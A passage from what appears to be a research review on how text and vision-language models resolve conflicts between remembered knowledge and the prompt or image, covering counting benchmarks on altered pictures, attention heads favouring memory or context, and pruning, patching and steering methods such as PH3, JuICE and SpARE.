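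A third explanation is that counting is harder for these models than naming a colour, even when no expectation interferes. On CounterCount's altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy did not fall in this way on normal pictures, because a model that has learned the usual number can answer without counting. This difficulty has no real counterpart in text, where a short sentence is easy to read.

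A high share of remembered answers can mean that memory overrode a correct count, or that the model could not count the parts and guessed the usual number. The flag results suggest that this distinction matters. In VLMBias, where the task was to notice one star or stripe more or fewer, the models scored 9.25%. In CounterCount, which includes a Japanese flag with two red circles, accuracy on flags averaged 78%. The two benchmarks tested different models, but two circles are also far easier to count than the 49 or 51 stars of an altered American flag.

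Difficulty does not fully explain the errors either. Comparing the sizes of two objects is harder than naming a colour, yet the models in Visual CounterFact reported altered sizes correctly in at least 81% of cases. The extra legs are also visible enough to count. People who saw a VLMBias animal for two seconds counted the altered legs correctly in 93.75% of cases, and Moondream-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that counts by marking locations, did so in 74.36%. People who had only 0.2 seconds were right half the time and gave the usual number in 34.44% of cases, so they too rely on expectation when they have barely seen the picture.

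Vo and colleagues tested whether the visual encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a small model whose language part has half a billion parameters, detects an animal's extra leg. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for nearly all the five-legged animals. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

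The gap is striking, but its cause is not certain. The same model distinguished four plain rectangles from five in only about 66% of cases, so it counts poorly even when the objects have no usual number. The classifier may also have learned to detect traces of image editing, since adding a leg took an extra editing step. And a classifier trained for one distinction can use information that the language model never learned to use.

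In another test, Vo and colleagues showed the five leading models the normal and the altered animal side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models answered correctly in 11.76% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to the models' bias towards prior knowledge, but a model that failed to detect the extra leg would give the same answer.

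The strength of the expectation may also matter, as it does in text, where context more readily overrides what models have learned about obscure subjects. CounterCount's categories allow a rough test. Models gave the usual count for 73% of altered bugs but only 9% of altered houses. Insects almost always have six legs, whereas real houses vary in their number of chimneys, so the expectation about houses is probably weaker. Mythical creatures, such as the unicorn with its single horn, were nearly as hard as bugs, with accuracy of 29% for the creatures and 20% for bugs. Flags also have fixed designs, but models did well on them. The categories all differ from one another in more than one respect, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the strength of the expectation.

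### Whether the prior is linguistic

Alzahrani and colleagues saw almost no change when they left the subject's name out of the question, although the term "language prior" suggests that words cause the error. Vo and colleagues instead added names to their neutral questions, for example by asking about a "Sudoku puzzle" instead of a "puzzle". Across Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, accuracy fell by an average of 4.75 points and the share of expected answers rose by 5.32. Most of the effect came from the chess pieces, where accuracy fell from 26.56% to 9.03%. Accuracy on the animals did not fall, but it was already 0.09%, too low to show whether names matter there. Printing the subject's name above the picture lowered average accuracy across all five models by 4.49 points.

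The two studies differ on whether naming the subject adds to the errors, perhaps because they used different models and pictures. In both, the models made most of their errors without a name, so a name isn't needed to cause them. The other possible cause is the sight of the subject, which Alzahrani and colleagues tested by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, so that a model could still count them but would find it harder to recognise what they belonged to. Averaged over the 16 models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points and the share of remembered answers fell by 4.8 points.

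This supports the view that recognising the subject triggers the recall, but the effect is small. The researchers point out that the shape of a leg or feather can still reveal a bird, so the blur only weakened recognition. It also left one area sharp, which may have helped models by drawing attention to the right place. The experiment did not separate this effect from that of weaker recognition.

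Alzahrani and colleagues conclude from the naming test that the knowledge must come from the vision side. The evidence doesn't establish this, because an image can trigger a memory that the model learned from text. A model could recognise a parrot by sight and then recall from text how many legs parrots have. It could also have learned the number from pictures of parrots, nearly all of which show two legs. Changing the question cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

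The patterned grids in VLMBias show that an expectation can also arise without stored knowledge of the subject. The number of marks per cell rises steadily towards the centre of each grid, except in one cell. In 43.45% of cases, models asked about that cell gave the number that would fit the pattern. The training data could not have taught them what that cell should contain, so they must have inferred it from the rest of the picture. Some of what looks like a language prior in other pictures may also be pattern completion.

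The CounterCount study's term, "knowledge prior", is more accurate for animals and logos because it doesn't specify where the expectation comes from. The source matters for the comparison with text models. If a model learned from text that parrots have two legs, it may recall that number the same way it recalls the location of the Eiffel Tower, but prompted by a picture instead of a name. If the expectation arises in the visual encoder, a text model has no equivalent.

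## The attention heads that settle the conflict in text models

To judge whether a picture triggers the same recall as a name, we need to know what happens inside a text model when its prompt contradicts its memory. Researchers have looked mainly at the attention heads that deliver an answer to the final position. The first studies described a few heads with fixed roles, but later ones found that a head's role can depend on the prompt.

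### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They applied the logit lens to one head at a time and compared the scores for "London" and "Warsaw" to see which answer the head promoted more strongly.

Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, has 384 heads. Yu and colleagues picked one in layer 15 as a memory head and one in layer 19 as an in-context head. They multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, which reversed its contribution and weakened it slightly. Over 62,992 prompts, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. After the edit, how often a country appeared in the training data no longer affected the answers.

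Pushing the model towards memory was harder, and amplifying the same head raised remembered answers only to 50%. The words this head promoted most strongly were largely geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same edit to CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of facts, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer in-context answers and more invalid ones. The head may only supply place names and have no general role in choosing between memory and context.

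In *Competition of Mechanisms*, an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind WHOOPS-AHA!, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that a head can favour the remembered answer without retrieving it. They tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of such cases, the model preferred the false word (here "Google") to the true one ("Apple"). Attention layers contributed more than MLP layers to the gap between the two words' scores, and two heads near the end of the network accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in favour of the true word. But both heads attended mainly to the false word and lowered its score, and did little to raise the true word's score.

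Ablating the two heads cut the share of remembered answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention weight on the false word by five raised the share to 50%. The same edit to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the order of events in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1,200 heads. Their results fit the two-step account of factual recall and add a stage between the steps, in which attention carries the content of the question to the final position. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention from the final position to the false capital made the remembered answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made that answer less probable. They concluded that the conflict arises in the later layers, where memory heads and context heads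 deliver different answers, and suggested that the two kinds of head have mutually exclusive roles.

They also tried prompts that stated both the true capital and a false one. GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it mostly copied the name from the prompt instead of recalling it. This suggests another explanation for what Xie and colleagues called confirmation bias. When one of two passages supports a model's memory, an answer that matches the memory may still come from the passage.

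To change the outcome, Jin and colleagues developed a pruning method called PH3. It first measures each head's own effect with a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it again with a meaningless placeholder in place of the false capital.
3. Return to the original prompt, hold every other head at its recorded output, and give one head its output from the second run.

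The resulting change in the two answers' scores is due to that head alone. PH3 then zeroes out the heads that most oppose the desired answer. On average across eight models, pruning context heads raised the share of answers giving the remembered capital from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning memory heads raised the share giving the prompt's capital from 50.3% to 88.8%.

Jin and colleagues selected the heads using questions about capitals, and pruning them worked less well on other facts. In GPT-2 XL, pruning raised the share of remembered answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. They did not test what other abilities the pruned models lost.

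### Heads that change roles

These results came from short, repetitive prompts, and some weakened when researchers varied the material. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met the original study's condition that the model know the fact. After they filtered the data again, the main findings held for GPT-2 and Pythia. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, though, heads were much less specialised. One head strongly promoted the false answer, while support for the true one came from many heads.

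The false word's score also fell markedly when a question replaced the repeated sentence, so part of the original effect probably came from the model completing a sentence it had just seen. More than half of the original data concerned vehicles and electronics, and the edit to GPT-2's two heads failed for topics that were rare in that data.

A more basic problem is that the same head can work against the context in one prompt and for it in another. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed individual heads from a small Gemma model and compared the effects after a bare false sentence and after a fluent passage making the same claim. Of the four heads whose removal most helped the in-context answer after the sentence, removing two of them hurt that answer after the passage. Removing one head in layer 9, for example, raised the probability of the in-context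 answer by 0.13 after the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the passage.

Li and colleagues call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. A label such as "memory head" therefore describes what a head does in a particular kind of prompt. Even irrelevant text might change a head's role, since it can greatly change the model's answers. When Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that came from the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. In several newer models, the same text lowered that share.

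Edits that help individually can also interfere with one another. After a fluent false passage, the Gemma model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer model that has one head per layer and can recall facts and copy words. The second head can attend to the word to be copied, with a strength set by C₁, or to the subject of the fact, with a strength set by C₂. C₃ and C₄ determine how strongly the head promotes the copied word and the remembered answer, respectively. The model gives the remembered answer when exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄.

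The second head needs the first to find the word to copy. Removing the first head makes the second recall the fact instead, so removing both destroys the recall that researchers wanted to restore. Li and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training produces a head with both functions. However, their proof uses a model with one head per layer, which leaves little room for separate heads to handle each function, so it does not establish that large models must work this way.

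### Running the model twice

Their remedy, Just Run Twice (JuICE), avoids both problems by choosing only heads with a consistent effect and by recording their outputs before changing anything. It works as follows:

1. Take four example questions, each with no conflict, with a bare false sentence and with a fluent false passage.
2. Strengthen and weaken each head in turn, and measure how the probability of the desired answer changes.
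3. Discard any head whose adjustment hurts in any of the three conditions, and keep the five or ten with the largest total benefit.
4. Run the model on the new prompt without changes and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
5. Run it again, adding a multiple of each saved output to the same head. The multiple is positive for heads that help and negative for heads that hurt.

The adjustment uses outputs from the unaltered run, so changing an early head cannot distort the correction to a later one. The table shows how often each model gave the correct remembered answer, averaged over six kinds of facts. JuICE chose its heads using only facts about capital cities, while PH3 had 200 examples for choosing its heads.

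| Model | Sentence: no edit | Sentence: PH3 | Sentence: JuICE | Passage: no edit | Passage: PH3 | Passage: JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11.3% | 41.1% | 75.3% | 0.2% | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9% | 82.0% | 82.5% | 0.2% | 54.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.0% | 78.1% | 84.2% | 0.4% | 39.2% | 84.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 29.0% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 1.8% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Phi-2 | 31.8% | 34.3% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.2% |
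| StableLM 2 1.6B | 14.1% | 64.5% | 71.8% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 63.5% |

The advantage over PH3 is largest for fluent passages, where heads chosen on bare sentences are most likely to have changed roles. Part of the gain comes from the second run, since the Gemma model reached 52.7% on passages with the same heads and one run, compared with 73.4% with two. The memory also survives a fluent false passage. Llama 3 almost never gave the remembered answer after one, but adjusting ten heads recovered it in most cases.

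JuICE was less reliable at making models follow the context. It raised Llama 3's score from 24.5% to 75.4% on a task that asks for an unexpected ending to a proverb, but only from 18.5% to 35.3% on NQ-Swap, the altered search questions from Longpre and colleagues. On NQ-Swap, a method that adjusts only the final word probabilities did better in three of the six models. JuICE also leaves the user to decide which source to trust, and the extra run takes time and memory.

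### Neurons that restrain copying

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) examined entropy neurons, a small group of units in the last MLP layer that also affect copying. These neurons write mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect in the final conversion to word scores. They change the model's confidence but only moderately affect which words rank highest.

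The researchers fixed the entropy neurons at their average activation and compared the effect with that of fixing 100 random sets of the same size. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, had 12 entropy neurons. Of its answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory, 2.5% changed to the prompt's answer when these neurons were fixed, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. The largest such shift in any model was 6.2%, in Llama 3 8B. Entropy neurons therefore seem to restrain copying from the prompt, but they rarely decide between memory and context, since 99.5% of the remembered answers in Phi-1.5 stayed the same.

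### Steering by direction

Other researchers have looked for the choice between sources in the residual stream, without attributing it to particular heads. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's vectors whether a passage contradicted the model's memory. The classifiers did best on vectors from the middle layers, before the two answers separate clearly under the logit lens.

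The steering method SpARE uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. SpARE finds the features that best predict whether a model will answer from the passage or from memory. As the model runs, SpARE subtracts the features linked to the unwanted source and adds those linked to the other. On NQ-Swap, steering Llama 3 8B toward the passage raised its rate of answers from the passage from 42.7% to 77.7%, and steering it toward memory raised its rate of answers from memory from 26.6% to 47.5%.

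The edit has to both subtract and add features. When the researchers only subtracted features, the model gave neither answer, and only adding features was worse than making no edit. Zhao and colleagues found that every method they tested was less effective at steering towards memory than towards context, as Yu and colleagues had found with single heads. Jin and colleagues' pruning results don't show this asymmetry, so it may depend on the method or on how firmly the facts are stored in the model.

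Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found that a single direction could control whether a model answered from context or memory. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions such as "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context". They patched attention outputs between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, although the in-context answer became probable only after layer 24. The model apparently selects a source before it retrieves the answer.

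The researchers then learned a direction u in the vector h at layer 16 and replaced whatever the vector contained along it with a fixed value c:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

With c set to 6 the model used the context, and with c set to −6 it used its memory, even though the prompt no longer contained an instruction. It gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had instructions and no steering. Steering along the same direction gave 73% in the standard chat version of Llama, which had not been trained on the task. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

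This could explain why heads change roles. Layer 24 was essential for producing both the remembered and the in-context answer, so its heads may retrieve whichever one the earlier signal selects. This inference combines two papers that used different models and prompts. Steering shows that the direction is sufficient to determine the answer, but does not prove that an ordinary conflict, with no instruction about which source to use, is settled along the same direction.

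### Tests for a shared mechanism in a VLM

If VLMs settle conflicts between memory and images in the same way, experiments on them should show the following:

- **Late heads:** Rescaling a few attention heads in the later layers should switch answers between the remembered and the visible number of legs, without producing many unrelated answers.
- **Attention to the evidence:** Those heads should attend to the image tokens that cover the altered detail. Some heads that favour memory should work by lowering the score of the visible answer, as GPT-2's do with the false word.
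- **Transfer from text:** Heads chosen using false sentences should have the same effect on altered pictures in the same VLM. If text and pictures depend on different heads, the two mechanisms may be similar but are not shared.
- **Changing roles:** A head's effect should vary with the strength of the visual evidence, for example between a whole five-legged dog and the same legs on a plain background.
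- **A common direction:** A direction learned from text instructions should also control whether the model reports the colour of the strawberry in the picture or the usual colour of strawberries.
- **Recovery of the evidence:** Steering away from memory should produce the correct count. If the model stops answering "four" but then guesses, the language model probably never received a usable count.

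## The attention heads that settle the conflict in vision-language models

Researchers agree that vision-language models also have a small number of attention heads that strongly affect whether an answer comes from memory or from the picture, and that most of these heads are in the second half of the network. They disagree about whether the heads do anything special in a conflict, and about whether memory or the picture takes effect first. Most of the experiments use recoloured objects or absurd scenes, where models usually answer from the picture, so the results may not hold for pictures of five-legged dogs, where they usually answer from memory.

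### Heads that favour the picture and heads that favour memory

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the unfinished sentences of WHOOPS-AHA!, such as the one about the howling wolf. At the end of each sentence, they read the output of each attention layer, MLP layer and attention head, and recorded whether the commonsense word ("moon") or the word that matched the picture ("sun") scored higher.

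Few of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT or the 768 in Gemma 3 12B strongly preferred either word. The researchers selected the 20 heads that most favoured the commonsense word (the memory group) and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture (the picture group). Most of these heads were in the last layers. On average, heads in the memory group favoured the commonsense word in 85% of scenes, compared with 15% for heads in the picture group.

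Whole layers of LLaVA-NeXT divided in a similar way. Attention layers leaned towards the picture from about layer 15 of 32, most strongly in the last four, while MLP layers leaned towards memory, most strongly in the last one. This is plausible because only attention can bring information from the image to the final position. The picture heads put 61% of their attention on image tokens, compared with 29% for the memory heads and 22% for the average head. However, intervening on the last three MLP layers barely changed the results, which suggests that their lean towards memory doesn't decide the answer.

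Changing the heads had a much larger effect. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the picture heads' attention to image tokens by 1 − λ and the memory heads' attention to text tokens by 1 + λ, with λ between −3 and 3. Positive values, which favour memory, increased the share of scenes in which the commonsense word scored higher. That share rose from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 18% to 83% in Gemma 3. Negative values lowered it to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT. The same change to 100 random heads made no real difference.

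This is a strong edit. At λ = 3, it multiplies the picture heads' attention to the image by −2, so they subtract what they would normally add, and it quadruples the memory heads' attention to the text. In LLaVA-NeXT, it also pushed the commonsense word from an average rank of 3 in the vocabulary down to 31. The commonsense word outranked the picture's word more often after the edit, but the model would often have chosen some other word if it had been writing freely.

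The picture heads attend to the right part of the image. In 20 images where the researchers outlined the contradicting object, these heads typically gave it 4.4 times as much attention as the background in Gemma 3 and twice as much in LLaVA-NeXT. Random heads attended to both almost equally. When the researchers blanked out the patches that LLaVA-NeXT's picture heads attended to most, the model favoured the commonsense word far more often, with the rate levelling off at around 80% of scenes. Blanking random patches changed little.

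Ortu and colleagues repeated the search on the recoloured objects of Visual CounterFact and found many of the same heads. The overlap was 13 of the 20 picture heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of 20 in Gemma 3, and 10 of the 20 memory heads in each model.

### Whether the heads work only in conflicts

Ortu and colleagues believe that the picture heads affect the answer only when memory and image disagree. They blocked these heads' attention to the image on POPE, a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about which objects a photograph contains. Accuracy stayed at 84% in Gemma 3 and 87% in LLaVA-NeXT. It fell to 50% without any image, so the questions did require the image.

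Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, chose heads by the same method but came to the opposite conclusion. They tested eleven open models that take in images in eight different ways, and subtracted the score of the remembered answer from the score of the picture's answer. In all eleven, the evidence moved from the image tokens to the final position at between 53% and 74% of the network's depth. In most of them, heads located mainly after that point wrote it into the answer. The evidence followed the same route when the picture agreed with the model's expectations.

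The POPE result does not rule this out. A photograph of a dog contains many clues that a dog is there, and other heads may pick them up when 20 are blocked. The control was also milder than the main experiment, because it set the attention to zero instead of reversing it. Vankadaru and DuTell also tested a mild edit on conflicts, replacing each picture head's output with its average. This turned only 11.8% of LLaVA-NeXT's picture answers and 1.8% of Gemma 3's into remembered ones, and 25.2% for Emu3, the most affected model. If most picture answers stay the same without these heads even in a conflict, the same result on POPE is weak evidence that the heads matter only in conflicts.

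Strengthening the heads did not reliably make the model answer from the image either. It worked in between 12% and 33% of the cases where the model had answered from memory. Sharpening the object that contradicted the model's memory, or cropping the image to that object, did not help.

The same study measured how two influences combine, the clarity of the image and the strength of the expectation:

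log-odds(picture wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

Here τ falls as the researchers blur the image or add noise, and π is the model's preference for the remembered answer when it sees no image. Both had the expected effect in ten of the eleven models, and neither changed the effect of the other. By the study's measure, they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between conflicts. The location of the damage mattered much more. Blurring the contradicting object lowered the lead of the picture's answer by 0.59 to 1.91 points in the model's raw scores, whereas turning an equally large area elsewhere grey lowered it by at most 0.13.

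### Removing the heads that bring in memory

Lietzow and colleagues looked for heads by patching between their two questions about the blue strawberry, what colour it is here and what colour strawberries usually are. They kept only the objects for which the model got both answers right, which left between 73 and 212 of 467, depending on the model. Then they patched one component at a time at the final position, in both directions, and calculated

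R = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

where D is the score of the usual colour minus the score of the altered one. The source is the run that supplies the output, and the target is the run that receives it. If R is 0, the component made no difference. If R is 1, that component alone was enough to reproduce the balance of scores from the other run.

Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network. Most were "promoting" heads, which moved the answer towards the one given in the source run. When the researchers removed all the promoting heads at once and asked for the usual colour, the model switched to the colour in the picture in 68% to 96% of cases. When the question was about the picture, only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models report the picture by default and need additional mechanisms to override it with memory.

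The way Lietzow and colleagues chose the heads could produce much of this asymmetry. The promoting heads are the ones that respond to the difference between "here" and "usually", so a model without them may lose track of the word "usually". The researchers acknowledge this problem. As a check, they kept the question fixed and varied the picture, so that the search would find heads that carry the visible colour. The table shows how many answers changed when they removed the promoting heads found by each method.

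| Model | Question varied: memory answers changed | Question varied: picture answers changed | Picture varied: memory answers changed | Picture varied: picture answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

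The researchers read the check as support, because even 40.6% is well below 68%. But in three of the five models the asymmetry reversed, and removing heads chosen by varying the picture changed picture answers more often than memory answers. Only the PaliGemma models kept the original pattern. The finding that picture answers are hard to change holds up better. Removing any one set of heads changed at most 40.6% of them, which fits the small effects that Vankadaru and DuTell found. Lietzow and colleagues suggest pairing each of the two questions with each of the two pictures in one experiment, which would show whether the heads do anything in a conflict beyond responding to the wording and the image separately.

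The promoting heads seem to do two jobs. Some late heads write the answer. When the researchers converted the difference between such a head's outputs in the two runs into word scores, the altered colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of cases. Most of the other promoting heads almost never produced the colour in this test, but removing them still changed answers, so they probably control which information reaches the writing heads. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they do this by shifting attention between image and text, and the share on the image was 19 to 24 percentage points higher for the question about the picture. In PaliGemma, the heads attended to the image about equally for both questions but took different information from it.

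Models also differ in how much a single head affects their answers. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head in layer 15 changed 58.7% of memory answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head changed at most 9.4%, and the effect came from 21 heads together. Removing MLP layers had less effect than removing heads in every model, although in Qwen2.5-VL 3B it still changed 74% of memory answers. Lietzow and colleagues think that MLP layers amplify memory once the heads have selected it.

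To test whether the heads deal only with colour, the researchers repeated the whole procedure on 42 scenes from WHOOPS!, such as a snowplow clearing sand. They found 66 of the original 74 promoting heads again across the five models. Removing the heads found on these scenes changed 38% to 59% of memory answers and 4% to 14% of picture answers, though these figures are rough because each model had only 17 to 33 usable scenes. The repeat shows that the heads are not specific to colour, but it does not resolve the problem with the wording, because the two runs again differed only in the question.

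### Steering between the picture and memory

Golovanevsky and colleagues changed the choice of source without looking for individual heads. Their method, Pixels Versus Priors (PvP), uses the vectors at the last word of their "this" and "most" questions about the same altered picture. The steering vector is the average difference:

S = mean(h_this − h_most)

Adding S to the model's vectors over several middle or late layers pushes the answer towards the picture, and subtracting it pushes the answer towards memory. The table shows how often this changed the answer as intended.

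| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards picture | Size, towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

On average, steering towards the picture worked for 92.5% of the colour inputs and 74.6% of the size inputs that a model had got wrong without steering. The steering vectors came from the same dataset as the test inputs. Steering towards memory worked about half the time for colour and less often for size.

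These rates look far better than the 12% to 33% that Vankadaru and DuTell recovered by strengthening heads, but the two results may concern different problems. The PvP vector is the difference between two questions, so adding it may do much the same as changing "most" to "this". That would help little when a model is already asked about the picture and still answers from memory. Vankadaru and DuTell found that neither steering attention nor adding a direction corrected such errors on natural photographs.

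In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the single-direction control that Minder and colleagues had found in text models. They fine-tuned six VLMs to obey instructions to use or ignore the image, because the original models followed both instructions too rarely to study. In each fine-tuned model, they used patching to trace the choice to a narrow band of layers, whose depth depended on the architecture. A direction learned there also gave better control over the original model, without any instruction in the prompt. But control was much less reliable with images than with text.

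### Whether memory or the picture comes first

Golovanevsky and colleagues found that the remembered colour emerges before the altered one in LLaVA-NeXT's layers. They showed the model an altered picture and asked what colour most objects of that kind are. Using the logit lens, they saw the usual colour rise in the middle and later layers and the altered colour overtake it only near the end. Lietzow and colleagues found the reverse order in the same model. Copying a final-position vector from the run about the picture changed at least half the answers from layer 12 of 32, while copying one from the memory run did so only from layer 31. The gap was smaller in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, where the corresponding layers were 18 and 21 of 28.

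The two methods measure different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Under the logit lens, the usual colour may score well early just because the question contains "strawberry", whether or not that affects the final answer. Patching shows when a copied vector is enough to change the outcome, given what the remaining layers can still do. In the run about the picture, those layers can still use the image and the word "here", so the effect of a memory vector copied too early may not last. On this reading, the results for LLaVA-NeXT agree that the picture keeps influencing the answer until the last few layers.

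The examples differ too. Lietzow and colleagues discarded every object for which the model failed to give the usual colour when asked, which left 80 of 467 objects for LLaVA-NeXT. In most of the conflicts that Golovanevsky and colleagues traced in this model, the picture's colour won even though the question was about most objects of that kind. One would expect a late switch from memory to picture in such cases, which Lietzow and colleagues left out.

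Memory does not always come first in the earlier study either. The leading answer changed in 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's colour conflicts, but in only 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. *Bigger Is Not Better*, which studied six model families, also reports that memory comes first, with models committing to the expected answer in the early layers before visual information begins to have an effect in the middle of the network. Nobody has run both methods on the same questions and examples to settle the matter.

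### When memory wins although the image got through

The most important cases for the comparison with text are those where the question is about the picture but the model answers from memory. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied these cases in ten VLMs, using Visual CounterFact and plain questions such as what colour the banana is. The picture's colour had a higher final score than the remembered colour in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, so failures were a minority.

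The researchers tested whether the failures happen because the colour never reaches the language model. They measured how much the model's vectors differed between a blue banana and a yellow one, and the difference was about as large when the model went on to answer "yellow" as when it answered "blue". Simple classifiers could also identify the colour from layers a tenth of the way through the network, equally well in both groups. This is good evidence that the model had the colour information but failed to use it. The study's other predictor of success, the gap between the two answers' final scores, is less informative. It correlated strongly with success across seven models, but success means that the picture's answer has the higher final score, so the correlation is close to true by definition.

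Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then patched vectors from a run with the normal picture into a run with the altered one, near the layer where the picture's answer usually starts to outrank the one from memory. Patching every position switched between 60% and 84% of answers from the altered colour to the usual one. Patching only the last position, the standard procedure in text models, switched between 0% and 1% of answers. Nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens.

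The experiment shows that at this depth the image tokens still hold the colour that the answer depends on. It doesn't prove, as they claim, that these layers determine whether the answer follows the picture or memory. The normal picture shows a yellow banana, so after the swap "yellow" correctly describes the image information in the model, and memory isn't needed to explain the answer.

It also helps to explain why patching the last position worked well for Lietzow and colleagues but badly for Nooralahzadeh and colleagues. Lietzow and colleagues tried every layer and found strong effects mainly in the second half of the network. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried one layer per model, which in LLaVA-1.5 was layer 12 of 32. According to Vankadaru and DuTell, image evidence reaches that model's last position at 58% of its depth, or about layer 19, so at layer 12 the last position probably held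 little image evidence to replace.

Adding a steering vector at every position raised the share of correct colours by only 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, from starting levels between 84% and 88%. It worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, the gain was 3.8 points near the start of the network and at most 0.3 points in the layers where the picture's answer becomes the leading one.

*Seeing or Knowing?* tests the harder case of counting with the altered animals from VLMBias, on which its three small models scored close to zero. The researchers trained an image generator on ordinary photographs to redraw pictures using only the image tokens from a model's last layer. They then gave it the tokens for the altered animals. People who checked the redrawn pictures found the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of them. The generator had never seen an altered animal, so it could not have learned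 to spot traces of editing, as the classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on an encoder's output might have.

Information about the extra leg therefore survives all the way through the language model, but the number five may not. Someone can redraw a five-legged dog by copying the position of each leg without counting them, and a model might likewise represent the animal's layout well and still be unable to work out how many legs it has.

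### Heads that choose between a caption and an image

Models have similar heads for conflicts that do not involve memory. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired photographs with false captions and asked Qwen2.5-VL about one or the other. Amplifying one "router head" tenfold helped the model report whichever source the question asked for. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, for example, it raised accuracy on questions about the image from 34.5% to 44.5%. Two other heads each favoured one source regardless of the question. On another dataset, amplifying the head that favours images lowered accuracy on questions about the caption from 86% to 55%.

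None of these three heads is among the 29 that Lietzow and colleagues found in the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, but the 29 do include head 24 in layer 18, another of Hua and colleagues' examples. Choosing between two sources in the prompt and choosing between the prompt and memory may therefore depend on partly different heads.

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found a few attention heads that copy a false number from the prompt, for example when a user asks about four waterlilies and the picture shows three. Removing these heads cut such errors by at least 40%. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports that MLP layers strengthen a model's language priors only when a conflicting statement has activated them. This fits the amplifying role that Lietzow and colleagues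 suggest.

### Comparison with text models

The clearest similarity is that a few heads in the later layers strongly affect which answer the model gives. PH3 and JuICE showed this for text models, and the picture and memory heads in VLMs are about as rare and sit at similar depths. Minder and colleagues found that a text model selects its source several layers before the answer appears, and the routing and writing heads in VLMs suggest the same order.

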